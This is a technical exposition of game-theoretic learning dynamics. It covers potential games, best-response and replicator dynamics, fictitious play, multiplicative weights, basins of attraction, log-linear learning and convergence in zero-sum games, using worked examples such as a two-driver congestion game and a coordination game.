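For each road in use, Rosenthal's sum adds the travel time with one user, the travel time with two users and so on, up to the actual number of users. With both drivers on A, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6 minutes, while their total travel time is 8 minutes. A driver who switches roads removes the last term for the old road, which is the driver's old travel time, and adds a last term for the new road, which is the driver's new travel time. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time. Since payoffs are minus the minutes, minus the sum is an exact potential P. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that every game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game.

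If driver 2 cared twice as much about each minute, P would be a weighted potential with w₂ = 2. Under an exact or weighted potential, a player's best reply to any mixture also maximises the expected potential. If driver 2 instead minimised the square of the minutes, P would only be an ordinal potential, and this would no longer hold for every mixture. For example, if driver 1 takes A with probability 0.81, B gives the higher expected P, but A gives driver 2 the lower expected squared time.

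### One improvement at a time

Suppose players switch one at a time, each to an action with a higher payoff. Every switch raises the potential P, so play never returns to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a pure equilibrium, where no player gains by switching alone. Every finite potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium. The same argument works with an ordinal potential.

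The argument does not usefully bound the number of switches. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that the pure equilibria of ordinal potential games can encode the solutions of any problem in PLS, the class of local search problems.

It also fails if players switch together. When both drivers are on A, each would save a minute by moving to B if the other stayed. If both move, each needs 6 minutes, and both then want to go back. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) traces the failures of aggressive learning rules to this kind of overshooting.

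### The potential along best-response dynamics

In best-response dynamics all players move at once, but continuously, and this removes the overshooting. Let P(x) be the expected potential when players mix independently. It is linear in each player's own probabilities, so moving player i in the direction bᵢ − xᵢ changes P at the rate P(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(x). If bᵢ is a best reply, adding up over the players gives

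dP/dt = Σᵢ [P(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(x)] = Σᵢ (player i's gain from best-responding)/wᵢ.

No term is negative, and all of them are zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so P is a Lyapunov function and play converges to the set of equilibria from every start.

This leaves open whether the limit is pure. For the drivers, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of choosing A. Then

P(x) = −5.8 − 5(x₁ − 0.8)(x₂ − 0.8).

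The pure equilibria, with the drivers on different roads, have P = −5. The mixed equilibrium (0.8, 0.8) has P = −5.8 and is a saddle point, since P rises in some directions and falls in others. Play can converge to a saddle point from some starts. If the drivers start with x₁ = x₂, they always have the same best reply and stay on the diagonal of the square until they reach (0.8, 0.8). From every other start they end on different roads.

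### Why almost every start leads to a pure equilibrium

The diagonal has no area, which is consistent with the theorem of Swenson and colleagues that, in almost every potential game, almost every start leads to a pure equilibrium. The direction of motion jumps wherever a best reply changes, so a standard proof that linearises the motion around the equilibrium does not work here. Their proof combines two facts that hold despite the jumps.

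The motion cannot squeeze a set of positive volume into a set of volume zero in finite time. While the best reply b stays the same, all distances shrink like e⁻ᵗ, so volume in a strategy space of dimension κ shrinks like e^(−κt), which is never zero. (The paper gives this rate as 1 instead of κ, but the argument works for any finite rate.) A whole region could still collapse onto a surface where a player is indifferent between two actions if the motion pointed towards that surface from both sides. This cannot happen because player i's indifference depends only on what the others do, and when player i's best reply changes, only player i's own motion jumps. The jump is parallel to the surface, so the velocity perpendicular to the surface is the same on both sides. For instance, driver 1 is indifferent on the line x₂ = 0.8, and crossing that line changes the motion of x₁ but not of x₂.

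Play that starts outside a small ball of radius r around an interior mixed equilibrium must cross the ball's surface to reach the equilibrium. The surface area is proportional to r^(κ−1), the speed of play is bounded, and tracing paths backwards for time T expands volume by at most a factor of e^(κT). If κ is at least 2, the volume of starting points from which play enters the ball within time T therefore goes to zero with r. This holds for every T, so the starting points from which play reaches the equilibrium in finite time have volume zero.

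Play might still approach the equilibrium x* without reaching it. The second fact rules this out. Let d be the distance to x*. Close to x*, there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ with

|P(x) − P(x*)| ≤ c₁d²  and  dP/dt ≥ c₂d.

The difference in potential is quadratic because the gradient of P is zero at x*. The growth is linear because the possible gains from switching grow in proportion to d, while players move towards pure strategies, which stay a fixed distance away. In the drivers' game the difference is 5|x₁ − 0.8|·|x₂ − 0.8|, and near the equilibrium P grows at least about as fast as |x₁ − 0.8| + |x₂ − 0.8|.

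If play converges to x*, the potential it still has to gain, g, is at most c₁d², so g falls at a rate of at least a constant times √g and therefore reaches zero in finite time. The paper instead bounds the time that play spends between distances d and d/2 from x* by a multiple of d, and adding these bounds over d, d/2, d/4 and so on gives a finite total. The drivers, for example, reach (0.8, 0.8) in 0.22 units of time if both start on A, and in 1.61 units if both start on B.

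So play either reaches an interior mixed equilibrium in finite time or never converges to it, and the starts that reach it in finite time form a set of volume zero. If the equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the probabilities of those actions shrink toward zero near it, and Swenson and colleagues apply the same inequalities to a projection of the path onto the face of the strategy space that contains the equilibrium. Since there are finitely many equilibria and play converges to the set of them, almost every start leads to a pure one. Almost every start also has a unique solution.

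### What "regular" excludes

The proof assumes that the game is regular, meaning that every equilibrium meets two conditions. First, every action that is a best reply is played with positive probability at the equilibrium. Second, the matrix of second derivatives of P, taken in the directions in which players mix, is invertible. The second condition gives the linear growth of dP/dt. It also rules out equilibria in which only one player mixes, because P is linear in that player's probabilities and the matrix would be zero.

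The drivers' game becomes irregular if road B takes 4 minutes per car. A driver who shares A then needs 4 minutes, the same as driving alone on B. Every profile in which at least one driver takes A for sure is an equilibrium, so the equilibria fill two edges of the square. If all payoffs are equal, every profile is an equilibrium, and the differential inclusion allows play to keep moving forever.

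John Harsanyi showed that almost all games are regular, but this does not imply that almost all potential games are. Two-player games with three actions each have 18 payoffs, and the exact potential games among them form a 14-dimensional space, which has volume zero in the space of all such games, so they could all be irregular without contradicting Harsanyi's result. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *Regular Potential Games*, therefore prove separately that irregular games have volume zero within each of these classes: the weighted potential games, the exact potential games and the games in which all players get the same payoff. They also conclude that almost all of these games have a finite, odd number of equilibria, as the drivers' game does with three.

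### Fictitious play

Monderer and Shapley proved that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria in every finite potential game. Stochastic approximation gives a proof that uses the potential P as a Lyapunov function. Equilibria with the same support are critical points of P restricted to one face of the strategy space, where P is a polynomial and so has only finitely many critical values. Since there are finitely many faces, P takes finitely many values on the equilibria, which is enough to extend the Lyapunov argument from continuous time to the discrete steps of fictitious play.

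The frequencies of play can converge to a mixed equilibrium. Suppose both drivers start on A and keep their current road when indifferent. After round 1 both switch to B, then both return to A until the share of A passes 0.8, and the pattern repeats. The frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium (0.8, 0.8), but the drivers are on the same road in every round. They average 4.4 minutes each, whereas they would average 3.6 if they randomised independently at the mixed equilibrium. If they broke one tie differently from each other, they would separate immediately and stay on different roads.

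This depends on the coincidence that the two drivers have identical payoffs and identical histories. Monderer and Shapley conjectured that fictitious play always converges to a pure equilibrium in generic two-player potential games, meaning all but exceptional ones. The theorem on best-response dynamics establishes a continuous-time version for any number of players, but with convergence only from almost every start.

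### Multiplicative weights and large steps

Replicator dynamics, the continuous limit of multiplicative weights, also raises the potential. In an exact potential game,

dP/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ xᵢ(a)·[vᵢ(a) − uᵢ(x)]².

This is the sum over players of the variance in payoff across the actions each player uses. It is zero only when each player's actions in use all earn that player the same payoff.

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, prove that the discrete rule converges to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games. Other no-regret rules can fail to converge in the same games, so the no-regret property alone does not guarantee this result. Palaiopanos and colleagues describe the result as applying to randomised versions of the rule, which converge with high probability if the steps are small enough.

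They then examine large constant steps and find that two almost identical versions of multiplicative weights behave differently. If an action has expected cost c, the exponential version multiplies its probability by (1 − ε)^c, and the linear version multiplies it by 1 − εc. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponential version is the usual rule with step size γ = −ln(1 − ε).

In their simplest example of non-convergence, two drivers choose between two identical roads, each costing 0.5 for a lone driver and 1 per driver if both use it. They set ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, so γ = 10. If both drivers choose road 1 with probability p, its expected cost exceeds that of road 2 by p − 1/2, so the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) fall by 10(p − 1/2) in each round. Near p = 1/2, the log-odds therefore change sign and grow by half in magnitude each round. From almost every identical pair of starts, play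 approaches a cycle in which both drivers' p alternates between about 0.86 and 0.14. With γ below 8, play from the same starts converges to p = 1/2.

When the two roads have different costs, Palaiopanos and colleagues construct examples that have cycles of every length and uncountably many starts from which play never settles into a cycle. This is chaos in the sense of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, who proved that a one-dimensional system with a cycle of length three is chaotic.

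These examples rely on identical starts, which reduce the game to one dimension. If the drivers' log-odds differ at all, the difference grows in every round, because the driver more likely to be on road 1 faces less traffic there. With identical roads and γ = 10, the drivers then end up on different roads. In this game, the set of starts that lead to the cycle has zero area.

The linear version converges to a Nash equilibrium from every interior start in every congestion game, provided that all factors 1 − εc are positive. Players may use different constants ε. Palaiopanos and colleagues derive this from an inequality that Leonard Baum and John Eagon proved in 1967. It concerns a polynomial Q with non-negative coefficients whose variables form probability distributions. If each variable is multiplied by the partial derivative of Q with respect to it, and each distribution is rescaled to sum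 to 1, then Q increases unless nothing changes. Palaiopanos and colleagues choose Q as a constant minus the expected Rosenthal sum, so that its partial derivative for an action of player i is proportional to 1 − εᵢc. The update is then exactly the linear rule. The limit need not be pure, since identical starts in the two-road game lead to p = 1/2.

### How long it takes

None of these theorems bounds the number of rounds, which can be enormous. Consider two players with m actions each who always receive the same payoff. The payoff is 1 at (1,1), 2 at (1,2), 3 at (2,2), 4 at (2,3) and so on, up a staircase to 2m − 1 at (m,m), and 0 everywhere else. From every step of the staircase except the last, one player gains 1 by moving to the next, and (m,m) is the only pure equilibrium.

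Fictitious play from (1,1) climbs the same staircase, but slowly. As in Shapley's game, a player switches to a new action only after the old one's lead is gone, and here that lead shrinks by only 1 per round. With four actions, play stays at the successive steps for 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds before it reaches the equilibrium.

| Actions per player | Moves with one improvement at a time | Rounds of fictitious play before (m,m) | Natural logarithm of the rounds |
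|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,025 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 54,332 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 4,745,359 | 15.4 |

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, extend this mechanism to FTRL. They prove that in some two-player potential games with m actions each, FTRL needs 2^Ω(m log m) rounds to reach an ε-equilibrium, where ε shrinks only polynomially in m. The Ω means that, for large m, the exponent is at least a constant times m log m. The result covers every penalty that treats all actions alike, including the one behind multiplicative weights, and step sizes proportional to 1/t^α with 0 ≤ α < 1.

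FTRL plays mixed strategies, so the proof must show that play cannot skip steps. After t rounds, a switch to a new action takes about t^α rounds, while the other player needs a number of rounds proportional to t to react, so the switches happen in order. The payoff matrix also has an extra row and column with large negative payoffs. Without them, FTRL would reach the best profile within a constant number of rounds from its usual uniform start.

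Anagnostides and colleagues prove that under FTRL with a small enough constant step, the potential P never falls, even if all players update at once, and the movement per round goes to zero. For gradient play and similar rules without long memory, a tiny movement implies that play is near an equilibrium. Under FTRL, play can almost stop away from equilibrium, at what the paper calls a spurious fixed point. Suppose that action 1 has payoff 1 and action 2 has payoff 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. After 900 more rounds, multiplicative weights with a step of 0.1 still gives action 2 a probability of only about 0.00005, whereas gradient play with the same step switches completely within 20 rounds of the swap. If FTRL does converge to a single profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the convergence proof for multiplicative weights does not yet extend to all FTRL rules.

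There is also an upper bound. Anagnostides and colleagues show that play under any no-regret rule reaches a 2ε-equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds if players take turns and adopt the rule's new strategy only when it improves their current payoff by at least ε. Here O means "at most a constant times". Every update raises P by at least ε, so there are at most R/ε updates, where R is the range of P. If an update happens in round T and play is not yet at a 2ε-equilibrium, the next one comes by round T(1 + C/ε) for some constant C, because a player who waited longer would have too much regret. Multiplying these factors gives (1 + C/ε)^(R/ε), which is smaller than the paper's bound because the logarithm of this product grows only like (1/ε)·ln(1/ε).

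With many players, a staircase can be much longer. If each of n players has two actions, the profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a unilateral change moves along an edge. A snake is a path along edges in which only consecutive corners are neighbours. With three players, one example is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Snakes can pass through a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ corners. Anagnostides and colleagues give every player a payoff equal to the profile's position on the snake, or zero if the profile is off it. Fictitious play from the start of the snake cannot skip ahead, and it needs 2^Ω(2ⁿ) rounds to come within 1/2ⁿ of equilibrium when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

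### Exponential convergence and exponential delay

Best-response dynamics, by contrast, converge exponentially fast in almost every exact potential game from almost every start, as Swenson and Kar (2017) prove in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*. Christopher Harris had conjectured exponential convergence for weighted potential games, and Swenson and colleagues extend the result to them. Pure equilibria of a regular game are strict, so near one of them the best reply stays the same and play moves straight toward the equilibrium. From then on, the distance to the equilibrium is c·e⁻ᵗ for some constant c.

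This is consistent with the slow games for two reasons. First, fictitious play runs on a logarithmic clock, so e⁻ᵗ corresponds to 1/n after n rounds. Second, the constant c can be large. If the best reply settles at time τ, then c is of the order of e^τ, which is the number of rounds fictitious play needs to reach that point. In the staircase with four actions, the row player first chooses row 4 in round 1,026, so the share of rounds spent on other rows is 1,025/n after n rounds. With six actions, the constant is above 4.7 million. Judging by the logarithms in the table, continuous time grows only modestly, roughly like m log m.

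Best-response dynamics is also slow from any start close enough to (1,1), because it follows the same staircase path. FTRL with a constant step is delayed in the same way, since it responds to average past payoffs almost as fictitious play does.

Swenson and colleagues note that c can be arbitrarily large for regular games close to irregular ones. If the payoff at one step of the staircase were only δ higher than at the step before, instead of 1 higher, the wait there would be about 1/δ times as long. At δ = 0 the two steps have equal payoffs, the game is irregular, and fictitious play never moves to the next step.

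## A two-by-two coordination game: which equilibrium learning reaches

Best-response dynamics reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every start in almost every potential game, but that theorem does not determine which one. In a small coordination game one can work out the answer for every start. Both players get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose A. Player 1 expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, so A is the best reply if q is above 1/3, and B if q is below it. Player 2 responds to p in the same way. The game therefore has two strict equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B), and a mixed one at p = q = 1/3. The players' common payoff is also the potential:

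P(p, q) = 2/3 + 3(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3).

The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point of P, as in the drivers' game.

### The boundary under best-response dynamics

If p and q both exceed 1/3, both players move towards A and play ends at (A,A). If both are below 1/3, play ends at (B,B). The interesting starts are those with p above 1/3 and q below it. Player 1 then moves towards B while player 2 moves towards A, so play heads straight for the corner (0, 1):

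p(t) = p·e⁻ᵗ,  q(t) = 1 − (1 − q)e⁻ᵗ.

The outcome depends on whose probability crosses 1/3 first. Player 2's probability crosses when e⁻ᵗ = 2/(3(1 − q)), and player 1's when e⁻ᵗ = 1/(3p). If 2p + q > 1, player 2 is first. A is then the best reply for both players, and play turns towards (A,A). If 2p + q < 1, player 1 is first and play ends at (B,B). If 2p + q = 1, both probabilities reach 1/3 together, and play is at the mixed equilibrium.

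This part of the boundary is the segment from (1/2, 0) to (1/3, 1/3). Its mirror image, on p + 2q = 1, runs from (0, 1/2) to the same point. The basin of (B,B) consists of a square of area 1/9 and two triangles of area 1/36 each, for a total area of 1/6. The basin of (A,A) covers the remaining 5/6. If the payoff for A were w instead of 2, with w at least 1, the same calculation would give the basin of (B,B) an area of 1/(w(w + 1)).

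### The boundary under replicator dynamics

The replicator equations for this game are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1),  dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 1).

Dividing one by the other and integrating shows that the ratio of p(1 − p)² to q(1 − q)² stays constant along every interior trajectory. At the mixed equilibrium the ratio is 1, so only starts with p(1 − p)² = q(1 − q)² can lead there. The difference between the two sides factorises into

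(p − q)·[p² + pq + q² − 2(p + q) + 1] = 0.

The first factor gives the diagonal p = q, along which play moves away from the mixed equilibrium. The second gives the boundary,

p² + pq + q² − 2(p + q) + 1 = 0,

an arc of an ellipse that runs from (1, 0) through (1/3, 1/3) to (0, 1). Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, derive this curve and integrate under it. The basin of (A,A) has area (9 + 2√3·π)/27 ≈ 0.736, and that of (B,B) about 0.264.

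In both cases the boundary between the basins consists of the starts that lead to the mixed equilibrium. The potential rises along every interior trajectory until play approaches an equilibrium. A strict equilibrium attracts everything near it, so if a start leads to (A,A), all sufficiently close starts do too. A start on the boundary therefore belongs to neither basin and must lead to the mixed equilibrium. Best-response dynamics reaches it within ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 units of time and may then stay or leave. Replicator dynamics approaches it but never reaches it, because the remaining distance shrinks like e^(−2t/3).

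### Same end points, different partitions

The game fixes the possible end points. Hofbauer notes in *Equilibrium Selection* that every strict equilibrium attracts nearby play under every evolutionary or adaptive dynamic. But the equilibrium reached from a given start can depend on the learning rule. The two rules lead to different equilibria on about 10% of the square of starting points, where best-response dynamics leads to (A,A) and replicator dynamics to (B,B).

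From the start (p, q) = (0.55, 0.1), for example, player 2's probability of A, q, rises quickly under best-response dynamics and crosses 1/3 while p is still 0.41. Under replicator dynamics, a rarely used action spreads slowly, so q has reached only about 0.15 when p falls to 1/3. Player 2 then turns back towards B.

Replicator dynamics also responds to the scale of payoffs. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by a factor r, the best replies do not change, and neither do the basins under best-response dynamics. Replicator dynamics, however, now moves player 2 r times as fast. As r goes to zero, player 1 is almost at a pure action before player 2 has moved, so the outcome depends only on whether q starts above 1/3, and the basin of (A,A) shrinks towards an area of 2/3. (In a stochastic game, the boundary can even move during learning, as the players' estimates of future payoffs change.)

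The disagreement can be much larger with three actions. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, study a single large population whose members meet in pairs. With two actions the basins are the same under both rules. With three, Golman and Page construct games in which the two rules lead to different equilibria from almost every start. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the population shares of the actions and N is a large number, the payoffs are

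- action 1: x₁ − N·x₂ − x₃/N
- action 2: 2 − N³·x₁
- action 3: 0

Actions 1 and 2 are strict equilibria. From most starts, both have negative payoffs, so action 3 is the best reply. Best-response dynamics moves the population towards action 3 until x₁, the share playing action 1, falls below 2/N³. The payoff to action 2 then becomes positive, and action 2 takes over. Under replicator dynamics, action 2 has by far the lowest payoff at first and almost dies out before the shares of the other two change much. Without action 2, the payoff to action 1 is x₁ − x₃/N, which is positive from most starts, so action 1 takes over.

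*Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) gives a condition that rules this out, again for one population. The game must have an unstable interior equilibrium, and replicator dynamics must leave it along at least one direction that points into the sector around the pure equilibrium where that equilibrium's action is the best reply. The two basins then share at least that whole sector. Castro uses Golman and Page's games to show what can happen when the condition fails.

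In a two-by-two coordination game with payoffs of zero for a mismatch, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the higher product of the two players' payoffs. Here it is (A,A), whose product is 4, compared with 1 for (B,B). Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, prove that a risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger replicator basin if play from the centre of the strategy space, (1/2, 1/2), also leads to it. Both players move towards A from the centre, so (A,A) has the larger basin.

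### Welfare weighted by basin size

Panageas and Piliouras treat the area of each basin as the probability of reaching its equilibrium from a uniformly random start. Replicator dynamics then ends at (A,A) with probability 0.736, where the players get 4 in total, and at (B,B) with probability 0.264, where they get 2. The average total is about 3.47. They call the best possible total divided by this average, 4/3.47 ≈ 1.15, the average price of anarchy. The ordinary price of anarchy divides by the total at the worst equilibrium instead. Here that is the mixed equilibrium, with a total of 4/3, so the ratio is 3.

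If (A,A) gives each player a payoff of w, the ordinary ratio is w + 1, which has no upper limit. The average ratio never exceeds 1.21, because the basin of (B,B) shrinks as the loss from ending there grows. Under best-response dynamics, that basin has area 1/(w(w + 1)), and the average ratio is at most about 1.10.

The averages require play to settle at one point, which is not obvious when equilibria form a continuum. Panageas and Piliouras prove that it does for replicator dynamics in congestion games with linear costs and in networks of coordination games. The potential implies only that play approaches the set of rest points, so they take any limit point of the trajectory and build a second Lyapunov function around it from relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This function falls whenever play is close to the limit point, so play cannot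 drift away along the continuum.

They also show that the starting points that lead to unstable rest points have total volume zero. For example, suppose the players form a star, in which one central player plays the coordination game with two others who do not play each other. The mixed equilibria then form a line. A curve of starting points leads to each of them, and together these curves form the surface that separates the two basins. For such stars of any size, and any w, the average price of anarchy is at most 1.42.

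These figures depend on two choices. The first is the uniform distribution of starts, which Panageas and Piliouras treat as an adjustable parameter. For instance, multiplicative weights with equal initial scores always starts at (1/2, 1/2) and, with small steps, always reaches (A,A). The second is the game's payoff levels, which can affect welfare without affecting the basins. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter 0. Subtracting 4 from every payoff a player can get against a stag hunter leaves the incentives unchanged and turns this game into the coordination game above, with hare as A. Replicator dynamics therefore ends with both hunting hare from 74% of starts, although both would be better off hunting stag.

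### Basins in large random games

The starting points divide differently again when players take turns best-responding with pure actions. If player 1 moves first, player 2's initial action alone determines which equilibrium they reach, so two of the four starting profiles lead to each one.

The same holds in larger games. In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) give each player K actions and rank all K² profiles at random from best to worst, using the same ranking for both players. A profile is an equilibrium if it ranks best among the 2K − 1 profiles in its row and column, so the expected number of equilibria is K²/(2K − 1), or roughly K/2. The row player moves first, so every basin consists of whole columns.

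Each equilibrium attracts at least its own column. About half of the columns contain no equilibrium, and better equilibria attract more of these. For large K, the expected basin size falls from e ≈ 2.72 columns for the very best equilibria to 1 column for the worst. This gives the best equilibria a modest advantage. By the paper's formula, play from a random start reaches one of the best fifth of the equilibria with probability 0.26 and one of the better half with probability 0.59, compared with 0.2 and 0.5 if every equilibrium attracted the same number of columns.

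Common interests are essential here. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares several kinds of random game in which players take turns. If the players have identical payoffs, play can end only at a pure equilibrium. If their payoffs are independent, the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 for any number n of actions per player, and the longest cycle has length of order √n.

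When both players best-respond at once, play may not converge even if their payoffs are identical. From (A,B) in the coordination game, the players swap actions in every round and get zero forever. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove that play in large two-player random potential games ends, with probability close to one, in a cycle between two profiles (a, b) and (a′, b′). The profiles (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria. If there are enough actions, play reaches the cycle within 16 rounds with probability 99%.

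We can see why by separating play into two chains of replies. One starts with player 1's reply to player 2's initial action, then player 2's reply to that, and so on. The other starts with player 2's reply to player 1's initial action. The players take turns within each chain, so the potential rises until the chain reaches an equilibrium. The players coordinate only if both chains reach the same equilibrium. This is unlikely in a large random game, which has about K/2 equilibria with basins of a few columns each.

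With three players, the replies no longer separate. In simulations with 50 actions per player, simultaneous best response usually reached an equilibrium, and the probability of reaching one approached 1 as the number of actions grew. There is no proof of this yet. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues add that small random perturbations would break the two-player cycle and restore convergence.

### Noise that never stops

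Noise can also move play from one equilibrium to another. Log-linear learning is the standard rule of this kind. In each round, one randomly chosen player picks action a with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)/ε), while all the others repeat their actions. This is the logit rule applied to the others' current actions. The player can therefore make mistakes, but the probability of a mistake decays exponentially with the payoff it loses (Borowski and Marden, 2015). The rule goes back to Lawrence Blume's work on large populations in which each player meets only a few neighbours. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) continues that work.

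In a game with an exact potential P, the long-run share of time at a profile a is proportional to exp(P(a)/ε). This is because, for any two profiles a and a′ that differ only in one player's action, the rule moves from a to a′ with probability c·exp(P(a′)/ε) and from a′ to a with probability c·exp(P(a)/ε), where c is the same in both cases. With these shares, moves in the two directions balance, so the shares do not change.

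For the coordination game, P is 2 at (A,A), 1 at (B,B) and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the long-run shares of time and the expected number of rounds to get from one equilibrium to the other.

| Noise ε | Time at (A,A) | Time at (B,B) | Rounds from (B,B) to (A,A) | Rounds from (A,A) to (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 18 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 300 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 44,000 | 970 million |

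Play leaves (B,B) only if one player makes a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1. Leaving (A,A) takes a mistake that lowers it by 2, which is much rarer. Play therefore spends almost all of its time at (A,A) as the noise ε goes to zero. A profile is stochastically stable if its long-run share of time does not vanish in this limit. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) states the general result that, in a potential game, only profiles that maximise the potential are stochastically stable.

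This guarantee differs from convergence. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, describe it as a guarantee on the percentage of time that play is at a potential maximiser. For any fixed ε, play leaves every equilibrium infinitely often with probability one, so it never settles. The long-run shares of time do not depend on the start, whereas under the theorems on convergence to a pure equilibrium, whether play reaches (A,A) or (B,B) does.

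Less noise makes the long-run shares more favourable, but it also makes play stay longer wherever it is. At ε = 0.1, a run of 10,000 rounds that starts at (B,B) will probably still be there at the end. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds how long log-linear learning takes in general potential games.

Lowering the noise during play can make play converge, but only if the noise falls slowly enough. With ε = 1/ln n in round n, the probability of a mistake is about 1/n at (B,B) and 1/n² at (A,A). The sum of 1/n is infinite, so play eventually leaves (B,B), while the sum of 1/n² is finite, so play leaves (A,A) only finitely often. Play therefore converges to (A,A) with probability one from every start. Convergence is slow because about half of the mistakes at (B,B) lead back to (B,B), and the chance that a run starting there has not yet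 reached (A,A) falls only roughly as 1/√n. If the noise falls faster, with ε = 1/(2 ln n), mistakes at (B,B) also have probability about 1/n², and play can stay at (B,B) forever.

The preference for the potential maximiser also depends on details of the rule. Consider a game in which both players get the payoff in the table:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 10 | −10 | −10 |

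Suppose the column player can move only between neighbouring columns. To get from (U,R) to (D,L), they must pass through M, and each of the two moves gives up a payoff of 9. The return takes only one mistake, which gives up 10. With little noise, play therefore spends most of its time at (U,R), although (D,L) has the higher potential. Without the restriction, leaving (U,R) would give up 9 and leaving (D,L) would give up 10, so play would spend most of its time at (D,L). A modified rule, in which the player compares the current action with one randomly chosen alternative, restores the preference for potential maximisers.

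The potential maximiser need not be the best outcome for the players. The stag hunt has the same potential as the coordination game, so at ε = 0.2 the hunters both hunt hare 99.3% of the time and get 2 each instead of 5. Engineers who use log-linear learning to coordinate machines can avoid this problem because, as Borowski and Marden point out, they can design the machines' objective functions so that play settles on the outcomes they want.

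## Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors and other zero-sum games

In a coordination game, the equilibrium the players reach depends on where they start, and some equilibria can be much worse for them than others. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, do not have this problem, because their equilibria form one convex set and each player gets the same payoff at all of them. In fictitious play, the frequencies of the players' past actions approach this set from every start, but convergence can be extremely slow, and in some games the frequencies keep moving around inside the set forever.

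### The value of a game and the duality gap

A single matrix M describes a zero-sum game. If the row player chooses row i and the column player chooses column j, the column player pays the row player M(i,j). Against a mixed strategy y, row i earns Rᵢ(y) = Σⱼ M(i,j)·y(j) on average. Against a mixed strategy x, column j costs Cⱼ(x) = Σᵢ x(i)·M(i,j). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

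max over x of minⱼ Cⱼ(x) = min over y of maxᵢ Rᵢ(y).

Both sides equal v, the value of the game. The row player has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least v, and the column player has one that holds the row player's average payoff to at most v.

A profile (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when x solves the problem on the left and y solves the one on the right. Because the two problems are separate, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. This fails in coordination games, where A and B each belong to an equilibrium but a player who chooses A against B gets nothing. Each player's equilibrium strategies also form a convex set, because if two strategies guarantee v, so does every mixture of them.

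The duality gap measures how far a profile is from equilibrium:

V(x, y) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(y) − minⱼ Cⱼ(x).

V equals the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, since the current payoff lies between the two terms. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

### Why the gap vanishes in continuous time

Suppose that the best replies under best-response dynamics are currently row i and column j. The players' strategies move straight towards them, so the two payoffs that define V change at the rates

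dRᵢ/dt = M(i,j) − Rᵢ,  dCⱼ/dt = M(i,j) − Cⱼ.

V is Rᵢ − Cⱼ, so M(i,j) cancels and

dV/dt = −V.

When a best reply changes, the old and new replies give equal payoffs, so V does not jump and the equation still holds for the new pair. Therefore V(t) = e⁻ᵗV(0), and play converges to the set of equilibria from every start. Brown had argued for this informally, according to *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games*, and Harris (1998) gave the standard proof in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) reviews Harris's argument before turning to games whose payoffs depend on a changing state.

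Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, extend the argument to payoffs that are concave in the maximiser's strategy and convex in the minimiser's. The equation then becomes the inequality dV/dt ≤ −V. They also obtain a new proof of the minimax theorem, because V is never smaller than the difference between the theorem's two sides, so the two sides must be equal if V goes to zero.

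In Shapley's game, the two players' payoffs do not cancel as the M(i,j) terms do above. For any two-player game, let W be the sum of the payoffs that the players' best replies earn against each other's average past play. The same calculation shows that dW/dt is the players' total payoff at the current pair of best replies, minus W. In Shapley's cycle, one player always earns 1 at that pair and the other earns 0, so W tends to 1. At the equilibrium W is 2/3, so play that follows the cycle cannot converge to the equilibrium.

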